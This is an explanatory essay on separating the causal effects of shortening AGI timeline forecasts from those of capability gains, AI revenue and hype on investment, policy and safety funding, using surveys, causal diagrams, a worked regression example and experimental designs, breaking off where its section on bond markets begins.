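# Separating the effects of AI timeline beliefs from those of capability gains and commercial success

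## What changed after 2020, and what might have caused it?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans on most cognitive tasks, or transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival. A timeline belief is a spread of probabilities over dates. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. In 2020, the best-known forecasts gave a 50% chance of such AI by around the middle of the century. By December 2026, some gave a 50% chance of it within four years.

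AI also became big business over those six years. Worldwide corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% from 2024, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a digest of Stanford University's yearly statistical report on the field. By 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union were all working on rules for AI. Donors also gave more to AI safety, the research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced systems from doing serious harm.

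Expecting AGI sooner is one explanation for the rise in investment, government action and safety funding. People who come to expect AGI in ten years instead of forty have a reason to build, legislate and give sooner. But in the same years AI systems also improved, companies sold many of them, and the press covered them heavily. Any of these could have caused the increases even if nobody had a view about AGI.

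### Four possible causes, and how to measure them

A *timeline belief* causes a decision when the expected date itself changes what someone does. For example, if a foundation's staff move the year by which they give AGI even odds from 2050 to 2035, the foundation might spend within a decade an endowment meant to last fifty years. Researchers learn about such beliefs mainly by asking people. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has an ongoing question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, for which anyone may enter a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines the entries into one estimate. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023. The Forecasting Research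 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel that includes AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

A *capability gain* is an improvement in what existing systems can do. For example, many hospitals adopted tools in 2025 that write up a patient's visit automatically, and Lynch cites physicians' reports of spending up to 83% less time on notes. A hospital can buy such a tool without having an opinion on AGI. Capability gains are commonly measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

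A newer measure of capability is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which a given system succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. The longest such "time horizon" was an hour and a half on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, it was three hours and six minutes, already within the range the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had predicted for the end of the year. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, relies on this measure but concedes that its tasks are unusually well defined, so the results may not carry over to messier work. In the comments on the essay, one reader cites a critic who thinks the METR graph should not change anyone's view at all, and another replies that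 other groups have found similar growth using different tasks.

*Commercial success* means revenue, users, contracts and profits from AI products already on sale. A cloud company with more orders than chips will build another data centre whatever its directors believe about when advanced AI will arrive. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $100 billion by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. Lynch finds that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, though the figure for the United States is 28.3%. Many of those users pay nothing, which is one reason to look at users and revenue separately.

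*Hype* is optimism that comes from publicity or other people's enthusiasm, without new evidence of capability or sales. For example, a firm might announce an AI strategy because its rivals have announced theirs. Hype is usually measured by the number of news articles about AI and the volume of web searches for it. Both are poor measures because they track attention, which also rises when a product works. Searches for ChatGPT would have jumped after its launch in late 2022 whether people were overexcited or had found it useful. To isolate hype, a researcher would have to subtract the enthusiasm that the technology deserved, and there is no agreed figure for that.

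People disagree about how much of the AI economy rests on hype. Schubert argues that hype is a more plausible explanation for share valuations and investments than for purchases, because people who use AI every day are unlikely to be mistaken about its value to them. In a reply to the essay, Yarrow Bouchard points out that the same revenue growth is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that earn well but do not lead to AGI. Schubert seems to have the stronger argument about whether the products are useful, but Bouchard's reply shows how someone could invest heavily because of AI revenue growth without changing when they expect AGI.

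### How far the forecasts moved

The usual starting point is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain uses, took that as a guide to the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, and projected when training on that scale would become feasible. The median projection was around 2052. Schubert notes that this date shifted by several decades depending on whether one compared training to learning over a single human lifetime, the evolution of human intelligence, or some other biological process.

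In later forecasts, people estimated dates directly. Metaculus has two long-running questions, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the history of the easier one.

| Source | What has to happen | Even-odds year (date of forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on the easier Metaculus question | One system passes a set of tests within reach of a typical college graduate | 2050 (early 2020); October 2042 (later); January 2026 (about a year after that) |
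| Metaculus, harder question | One system passes a long adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on tests of knowledge and coding | April 2030 (December 2026) |
| Grace and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence" | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 (2016); 2060 (2022); 2047 (2023) |
| Grace and colleagues, "full automation of labor" | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 (2022); 2116 (2023) |
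| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (spring 2026) |

Wherever forecasts from two dates can be compared, the later ones predict AGI sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates. On Metaculus, the mean estimate of the time remaining until AGI fell from 50 years to five within four years. The review judged none of the groups especially reliable.

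The year by which AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The questions stayed almost the same. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the answers.

Expectations about particular abilities moved much less. The two surveys shared 32 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry. The expected dates for these came forward by one year on average, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. This difference is weak evidence of hype. A change in general mood would shift a distant milestone like high-level machine intelligence more than specific tasks, but respondents in 2023 thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so those dates had little room to move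 by thirteen years. The year by which researchers saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence also moved little, from 2029 to 2027.

Researchers may have revised their forecasts too little. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. Specialists also disagreed widely with each other. In 2025, a quarter of those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Since forecasts lagged this far behind the systems, and differed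 this much between people looking at the same systems, they don't simply follow capability with a delay. That gives some hope of separating the effects of timeline beliefs from those of the technology.

The most aggressive recent revision comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

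### Why the forecasts disagree

In 2026, forecasts of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving still range from 2027 to 2050. Much of that spread comes from differing definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding. The system must be commercially available, beat strong professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

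The panel's median year also depends on a condition that summaries tend to drop. Experts gave an 80% chance that all this would happen before 2100, and named 2050 on the assumption that it would. To find their even-odds year without the assumption, divide 50% by 80%, which gives 62.5%. The experts put half of their conditional probability before 2050 and three quarters before 2065, so 62.5% falls between those years, at about 2057 by simple interpolation. (Medians from a panel do not combine exactly, so this is only approximate.)

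The wording of a survey question can greatly affect forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. These are nearly the same event, yet the answers were 69 years apart. The survey team could not explain the gap. The occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have made respondents more cautious. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, despite instructions not to.

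A second experiment in the survey varied how respondents gave their forecasts. Half named the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The rest gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. This difference does not explain the 2023 revision, because even the longer estimate was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years.

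Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about a milestone much like the one in the harder Metaculus question. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and the invited experts 2046. By 2026, on a different question from the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters were slightly ahead of the experts. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Surveys of AI researchers may also attract those who are optimistic about their field, a bias that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists among the method's known weaknesses.

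Forecasts on an open website can also shift because the participants change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that an aggregate can move when different people start answering, even if no individual has changed their mind. This is a serious concern for Metaculus, which many newcomers could have joined after ChatGPT made AI famous. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by following the same 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. On a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. So individuals did revise upward, but modestly, and on a question about the size of AI's impact rather than about timelines.

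In surveys of AI timelines, each respondent gives a few points, and the analyst must fit a curve to each set of points and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement.

An analysis of causes should compare each forecast series only with its own past. Treating the gap between Cotra's 2052 and Metaculus's 2030 as a 22-year revision mixes a change of opinion with a change of question. Timeline beliefs would affect investment and policy through people such as the finance director who approves a data centre or the minister who drafts a bill, and their views may differ from the average of 1,900 volunteers on a website.

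### What company leaders say in public

Heads of AI companies are among the few people who both hold views on timing and control large budgets, so their statements are an obvious source of evidence. In the autumn of 2024 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of AGI in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he was saying it was probably three to five years away. But these companies need capital and staff, and an early date helps to attract both, so a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* calls such statements a "weak data point".

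An executive's statement about AGI timelines is weak evidence of what they believe if they are raising money. Suppose that 90% of executives who privately expect AGI within five years would say so while raising money, and that 60% of those who privately expect it later would say the same thing. Hearing the statement then multiplies the odds that the speaker believes it by 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so a listener who started at even odds ends up at 60%. These percentages are invented, but in general, the more the incentive pushes everyone towards the same statement, the less a listener can learn from it.

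Todd, however, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. Someone who had read "six months" from a chief executive as "six to 18 months" would have done well. This is good evidence that the leaders' forecasts were fairly accurate, but it does not settle what they believed, because a forecast made as a sales pitch can still come true, and is more likely to if it brings in the money needed to make it happen.

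People with nothing to sell can also have a motive to forecast early dates. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier development in the same post that announces their 2027 forecast. They and the executives may be entirely sincere, but both groups have an audience to persuade. By contrast, the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded forecasters under a scoring rule, which gave the forecasters a reason to think about the question itself.

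### Everything moved at once

Grace and colleagues note that by the time their 2023 survey went out, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic had released rival chatbots. Two open letters about the dangers of AI had drawn many signatures and wide publicity, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to address AI regulation. The thirteen-year shift in researchers' forecasts therefore coincided with a capability gain, a new mass-market product, publicity about AI and the first policy moves.

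A release such as GPT-4 is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. It could lead a forecaster to predict an earlier date and, separately, lead a bank to buy software. Forecast dates would then get earlier as AI spending rose, even if no buyer had ever looked at a forecast.

Investment can also shorten AI timeline forecasts. It pays for chips and researchers, which improve the systems, and better systems lead people to forecast earlier dates. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought that AI would have progressed noticeably more slowly over the previous decade with half the funding.

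Some of the measures are not independent of each other. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) treat AI revenue as one possible basis for predicting when AI will replace human programmers, and their original model relied on METR's time horizons. Comparing such a forecast with revenue or capability would therefore show a connection that the forecasters had built in.

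Yearly figures from 2020 to 2026 give seven data points. Nearly every series trended in one direction over that period, except during part of 2025, when several well-known forecasters moved their dates later. Any two series with steady trends will correlate strongly, so the correlation between earlier dates and higher spending would look much the same whether the dates drove the spending or had no effect on it.

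## What would it take to show that a belief about dates caused a decision?

Anyone who claims that expecting AGI sooner raised spending is comparing the real world with what statisticians call a counterfactual, a hypothetical world that nobody can observe. In the real world, people came to expect AGI sooner and spent more. In the counterfactual, AI products, sales and publicity are the same, but the people who control the money expect AGI later. If they spend less, the difference is the effect of the timeline belief.

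In symbols, suppose that spending Y depends on timeline beliefs t, capability c, commercial success r and hype h. The effect on 2026 spending of the change in dates since 2020 is

Y(t₂₀₂₆, c₂₀₂₆, r₂₀₂₆, h₂₀₂₆) − Y(t₂₀₂₀, c₂₀₂₆, r₂₀₂₆, h₂₀₂₆).

The first term, what the companies actually spent, appears in their accounts. The second is what they would have spent if their directors had used 2026's AI systems and seen 2026's sales but still expected AGI around the middle of the century. Some people do hold this view, including the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who still named 2050 this spring.

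The comparison holds past and present sales fixed, but not expected sales. A director who thinks AGI is near will also expect larger profits from it, and that expectation is how the belief affects the budget. Holding expected sales fixed would remove the effect under study.

A testable claim also has to specify whose belief changed, by how much, and which decision it affected. "Shorter timelines drove the AI boom" specifies none of these. Evidence could count for or against a more specific claim, such as "If the directors of this cloud company had expected AGI in 2050 instead of 2032, they would have ordered 20% fewer chips in 2026." The effect also depends on which part of the probability distribution matters to the decision-maker. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the year for a 50% chance moved much further than the year for a 10% chance, so a donor who worries about a small chance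 of very early AGI would have had little reason to change plans.

### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In this case, arrows run from capability gains to timeline beliefs and revenue, and from both of those to spending. Capability gains also add to hype, which can affect both forecasts and budgets. Because the money buys computing power, a last arrow runs from spending back to capability, with a delay of a year or more.

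Personal characteristics, like capability gains, can confound the link between beliefs and spending. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) treats omitted variables as a central problem for any study of how beliefs affect decisions, and includes personal characteristics among the possible confounders. For example, an investor who likes risk and loves technology may expect AGI early and also buy AI shares, without either causing the other.

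If the question is instead how a capability gain raises spending, timeline beliefs and revenue are both mediators, meaning routes by which the gain has its effect. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on the direction of causation, which correlations do not reveal. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-variable model from nutrition research. Reversing the direction of causation between the suspected cause and the third variable turns a confounder into a mediator, but the correlations and the statistical test stay the same.

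If strong sales lead directors to expect AGI sooner, a researcher should control for sales. But if an early belief in AGI led a company to build the products that now sell, controlling for sales removes part of the belief's effect. Both are probably true of some AI companies, at different times.

The *direct effect* of a timeline belief is its effect with products and sales held fixed, as in the formula above. The *total effect* also includes later consequences, such as the better chips, better models and higher revenue that the first round of spending led to. The two are nearly the same for a decision made this quarter but could differ greatly over six years. People who disagree about whether timeline beliefs "caused" the boom may be talking about different effects.

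Mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing an effect between routes, so in principle it could show how much of capability's effect on spending passed through forecasts. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves that researchers can recover the average effect through a mediator (here, forecasts) if a condition called sequential ignorability holds. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) sets out the condition's three parts. Among people with the same background, the treatment (here, exposure to a capability gain) must be as good as random. Among people with the same background and treatment, the mediator must also be as good as random. Finally, each treatment and each value of the mediator must have some chance of occurring.

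Randomly assigning the treatment satisfies the first requirement but not the second. Even if a researcher could show a new model to randomly chosen investors, those who revised their expected dates most might differ in temperament from the rest. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) calls the second requirement particularly strong and urges researchers to calculate how much their results would change if it did not hold.

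AI poses a worse difficulty, because a model release raises revenue, which then affects both spending and forecasts such as Lifland and colleagues'. Revenue therefore confounds the link between beliefs and spending, and is itself affected by the release. According to *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024), researchers generally cannot recover the effect through a mediator (here, beliefs about dates) when such a confounder exists, even if they have measured the confounder. They would need further assumptions, such as that the release has the same effect on spending whatever people believe about dates, which is a strong assumption to make about AI investors.

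### A worked example

Suppose that capability news, C, drives both timelines and revenue. Let T be the amount by which forecasts shorten, R revenue and I investment, each measured from its average:

- C has variance 1.
- T = C + u, where u is everything else that moves forecasts.
- R = C + v, where v is everything else that moves revenue.
- I = 0.5T + 0.5R.

The terms u and v are independent of C and of each other, and each has variance 0.25. Timelines and revenue matter equally by construction. An analyst who does not know this tries to find out from data.

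T and R each have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 1, because C is the only component they share. The covariance of investment with T is 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.125, and its covariance with R is the same.

If the analyst regresses investment on timelines alone, the estimated effect is their covariance divided by the variance of T, or 1.125 / 1.25 = 0.9. This is almost twice the true effect of 0.5, because the regression attributes to timelines the effect of revenue that rose with them.

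Adding revenue to the regression solves the problem if the analyst observes both causes exactly. But nobody observes the timeline beliefs of the people who approve budgets. The analyst has a proxy, such as a survey or a forecasting website, which equals T plus independent noise. If the noise has variance 1, the proxy T* has variance 2.25. Its covariances with R and I are still 1 and 1.125, because the noise is unrelated to either. The standard formula for a regression with two causes gives:

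- Effect of timelines = (1.25 × 1.125 − 1 × 1.125) / (2.25 × 1.25 − 1²) = 0.281 / 1.8125 ≈ 0.16
- Effect of revenue = (2.25 × 1.125 − 1 × 1.125) / (2.25 × 1.25 − 1²) = 1.406 / 1.8125 ≈ 0.78

| What the analyst uses | Estimated effect of timelines | Estimated effect of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines only, observed exactly | 0.90 | not included |
| Both, observed exactly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both, timelines observed with noise | 0.16 | 0.78 |
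| Both, revenue observed with noise | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Revenue now seems five times as important as timelines, although the two matter equally, because revenue is measured better. A noisy proxy for timelines leaves out part of what really moved T. Revenue shares a cause with T, so it stands in for the missing part, and some of the effect of timelines is attributed to revenue.

Timeline beliefs are harder to measure precisely than revenue. Companies report revenue to the dollar, while AI forecasts can shift by decades with the wording of the question. We should therefore expect a regression to find a large effect of sales and a small effect of timelines even if both matter equally.

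Measurement error can also make timelines seem to have an effect when they have none. Suppose timelines have no effect, so that I = R, but the analyst has only a noisy measure of revenue. With the same numbers, the regression gives an estimated effect of 0.55 for timelines and 0.31 for revenue. Controlling for capability with benchmark scores could lead to a similar error. If the scores miss much of what buyers value in a model, the forecasts may act as a proxy for the rest and seem to have an effect of their own.

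Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often controlling for an imperfect measure of a confounder produces false findings. In their example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a statistically significant link in 92% of simulated data sets of 120 days each.

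More data makes this worse, because a bigger sample lets a test detect weaker associations, including spurious ones. With 30,000 observations, weak correlations of 0.2 and measures no more reliable than a typical single survey item, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 76% instead of the intended 5%. They also found that moderately reliable measures could do more harm than very poor ones. Zoh and colleagues trace this result to an assumption that the suspected cause and the confounder are equally well measured. Without that assumption, a better measure of the confounder always reduces the bias, so improving measures of capability is worthwhile even if they stay imperfect.

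Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that estimate measurement error along with the effects. For timeline beliefs, that could mean combining several surveys and forecasting sites to reveal the noise specific to each. This would work less well if the same publicity shifted all of them in the same direction.

Feedback makes the total effect of shorter timelines on investment larger than the direct effect. Suppose each extra unit of investment produces 0.4 units of capability news a year later, and each unit of capability news raises investment by one unit, half through timelines and half through revenue. A one-unit shortening of timelines then raises investment by 0.5 at once, by 0.2 the next year, by 0.08 the year after, and so on, for a total of about 0.83, of which only the first 0.5 is the direct effect.

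### Why there may be no percentage to find

Even in the worked example, where every number is known, the share of investment due to timelines has no single value. Investment has a variance of 1.125. Timelines alone account for 0.3125 of that, or 28%, and revenue alone accounts for another 28%. The other 44% arises because timelines and revenue move together, and the arithmetic gives no basis for assigning it to either.

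Dividing the credit is even harder when one cause strengthens the other. An AI company may need revenue to have money to reinvest, and a belief in early AGI to reinvest it instead of paying it out. Suppose that spending equals timeline pressure multiplied by revenue, and that between 2020 and 2026 timeline pressure rises from 1 to 3 and revenue from 1 to 4. Spending then rises by 11, from 1 to 12. If timeline pressure changes first, it adds 2 and revenue adds the other 9, so timelines get 18% of the credit. If revenue changes first, it adds 3 and timeline pressure adds 8, so timelines get 73%. Averaging the two orders gives 45%, but averaging is only a convention.

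The counterfactual at the start of this section has a definite answer here. With revenue at its 2026 level and timelines back at their 2020 level, spending would be 4 instead of 12, so the change in timelines accounts for 8 of the 11. By the same test, the change in revenue accounts for 9 of the 11. Each answer is correct for its own question, but the two shares can't be added, since they would total 155%.

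Two causes can also each be enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a company has enough orders to justify a data centre, and its directors are so confident of early AGI that they would have built it without any orders. The company would still have built if either the belief or the orders were absent, so by the counterfactual test neither made a difference, though it would not have built without at least one of them. A minister responding to both an alarming forecast and a public scandal could be in the same position.

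One solution is to look at a more specific decision. The orders might determine whether the company builds at all, and the directors' expectations might determine whether it builds for one gigawatt or three. Another is to count how many decisions would have changed under a different belief. If 100 companies built data centres and 30 of them would not have done so if they had expected AGI in 2050, then beliefs about dates made a difference in those 30 cases, although the other 70 could have had any mixture of causes.

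### Prices, sequences, models and documents

Several methods can separate the effect of beliefs from that of products, each under its own assumptions.

An event study compares the change in prices around a dated piece of news with price changes on ordinary days. Few other causes change much within a day or two, so the news probably caused any unusual jump. Researchers must assume that the news surprised investors and that nothing else important happened at the same time. To isolate the effect of timeline beliefs, they must also assume that the news changed expected dates but not expected sales. Most model releases violate that last assumption. Economists have applied the method to bond prices, which depend less than share prices do on any one company's sales. A new forecast published without a new product would better isolate timeline beliefs, though it may also bring publicity.

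Timing tests rely on causes coming before their effects. If a company signed its chip contracts in 2022, a change in its directors' forecasts in 2023 cannot explain them. The researcher has to date the decision itself, which may precede its announcement by a year or more, and to assume that published forecasts change when the decision-makers' own beliefs do. Showing that a forecast changed before a decision proves little if both followed ChatGPT's release, as nearly everything in this period did. A period when forecast dates moved later while capability and sales kept rising is more useful, because the suspected causes should then affect decisions in opposite ways.

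Researchers using a structural model write a decision as equations, then solve them again with a different belief about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and existing customers will pay $80 million over its life, in today's money. If the owners expect another $200 million if AGI arrives in that time, building makes sense when they put the chance above 10%. If customers will pay $110 million, building makes sense whatever the chance. The method gives an exact counterfactual, but the answer depends on the equations being right. If AGI is worth $50 million to the owners instead of $200 million, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%, and researchers have no market price from which to learn what AGI is worth to them.

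Historians and political scientists also use process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision from memos, minutes, drafts and interviews. An investment memo that projects a profit from signed contracts alone suggests that the company did not need to believe in early AGI to invest, while one that projects a profit only if it counts income from AGI suggests that it did. Process tracing assumes that the documents record people's actual reasons. That assumption is safer for private papers written before the decision than for speeches given afterwards, when a chief executive may be raising money or a minister may be defending a bill.

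### Experiments that change beliefs

Researchers can avoid confounding by changing people's beliefs at random. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a chain in which random assignment determines what information people see, the information changes their beliefs, and the beliefs change what they do. Some experiments compare the same person before and after seeing information. Others compare people who see information with people who see none, or compare groups who see different information.

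*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) gives an example of the last kind, in which Roth and Wohlfart told some Americans the chance of a recession according to an optimistic forecaster and others the chance according to a pessimistic one. This design would suit AI timelines well, because published forecasts disagree so widely that researchers could show people very different dates without lying to anyone. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues recommend varying true estimates in this way for questions that nobody can yet settle. They also warn against comparing people who get a forecast with people who get nothing, because receiving any information may affect behaviour, whatever its content. Reading any AGI forecast, for example, makes a person think about AGI.

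A harder problem is that people infer other things from a date. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines experiments that describe a foreign country as "a democracy" to some respondents and "not a democracy" to others. Respondents also inferred where the country was, so any difference in their willingness to attack it could come from beliefs about geography, trade or alliances. The experiment isolates the effect of democracy only if those background beliefs are the same in both groups, a condition called information equivalence. Researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments that the paper reviews.

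Someone who reads that AGI will arrive by 2030 may also conclude that today's systems are better than they had thought, or that AI companies are about to make a lot of money. If that person then supports stricter regulation, the date may have little to do with it. Researchers have already run an experiment on timelines and policy views, and the main thing to check is whether it also changed participants' beliefs about capabilities and profits.

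Dafoe and colleagues suggest placebo tests, in which researchers ask participants about background beliefs that the experiment should not have changed. In a timeline experiment, the researchers could ask both groups what AI can do today. If the group given the earlier date rates today's AI as more capable, the experiment has changed more than beliefs about the date.

They also tested three ways of preventing the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background facts reduced differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others. For example, telling everyone the same benchmark scores and revenue figures might still leave them with different ideas about safety. The third approach, a story in which chance determines the factor of interest, tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs, though it raised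 other issues. Such a story is hard to write for AGI. An earthquake that destroys chip factories would delay AGI by accident, but it would also make chips and data centres more expensive.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues propose using anchoring instead of information to change beliefs. Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. A researcher could ask half the participants whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, ask the other half the same question about 2070, and then ask everyone to estimate a date and make a decision. Neither question contains news about products or sales. The method assumes that the anchor affects the decision only by changing the belief. A date shifted by a survey question may also influence people less than one they reached on their own.

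Experiments on employers show why it matters which belief researchers change and which decision they measure. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisors using a register of the whole profession. Participants estimated how much of the core work in four occupations could be automated. A randomly selected group then saw official estimates beside their own, including 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisors. This group revised their beliefs upwards. They expected higher profits and reported more plans to train staff and adopt AI, but did not change their hiring plans. Job advertisements matched to their firms showed no change either.

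So the same change in belief affected training plans but not hiring. Evidence about one decision may therefore reveal little about another, even within one office. The experiment also concerned present capability. In their introduction, Brüll and colleagues describe the advisors' beliefs as being about the next decade, but their survey was about what could be automated as of 2024, and the official estimates refer to current technology. The experiment therefore shows that news about what AI can do may change a firm's plans without any mention of a date for AGI.

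### Comparing people who agree about today's AI

Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can compare people who agree on what current AI can do but expect different progress. If two managers rate today's systems equally but one expects far more by 2030, their views of today's systems cannot explain a difference in their spending.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) come close to finding two such groups in *The AI expectations gap*. They work with Anthropic, which put mostly the same questions to American adults and to its own staff in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the details. The survey asked 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was about what is technically possible, whether or not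 anyone would use it. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what it would be able to do in 2030.

| Survey answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (people in work) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 (people in work) | 5% | over half |
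| AI already cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

The first row shows that people can agree about the present and still differ by 52 percentage points about a date four years away. Beliefs about the future therefore vary for reasons other than how people judge current ability. This design needs that kind of variation, which is u in the worked example, the part of timeline beliefs that does not come from capability news.

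The last row is a problem for the design because staff get, or believe they get, much more out of today's AI than other users do. If an Anthropic employee and an accountant in Ohio make different decisions about AI, the reason could be their experience at work this year rather than their expectations for 2030. Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to calculate the growth rate that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and according to the Korean summary, beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

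The design assumes that the two groups are alike in everything relevant except their expectations. That is very doubtful when comparing Anthropic's staff with the public, because the staff chose to work at an AI company and depend on it for their income. The two surveys also differed. Members of the public had signed up to an online panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know".

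Comparing people within each group would be safer. Among both the public and staff, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups reason similarly about the labour market but start from different expectations of AI. This is still a link between two beliefs, and both could come from a gloomy temperament.

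Company executives might make a better sample, since they control budgets. In the survey behind *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Yet on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Researchers could compare the later spending of executives who report the same past effects but expect different future ones. But these expectations are modest and short-term, and an executive can hold them without any view on AGI. To test timeline beliefs, researchers would also have to ask executives when they expect AGI, then track their firms' budgets for several years.

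## Do financial markets respond to earlier arrival dates or to better products?

Investors who expect AGI soon can buy or sell assets based on that belief, and the resulting prices are public every day, so economists can study investors' expectations without a survey. Economists who study AI timelines this way have mostly looked at US government bonds, because the payments on these bonds do not depend on AI product sales.

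### Why bonds are easier to interpret than shares

The simplest government bond makes a single fixed payment on a set date. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until that date. An investor who pays $45.64 for a promise of $100 in 20 years earns 4% a year. If the price rises to $46.53, the yield falls by ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 3.9%.

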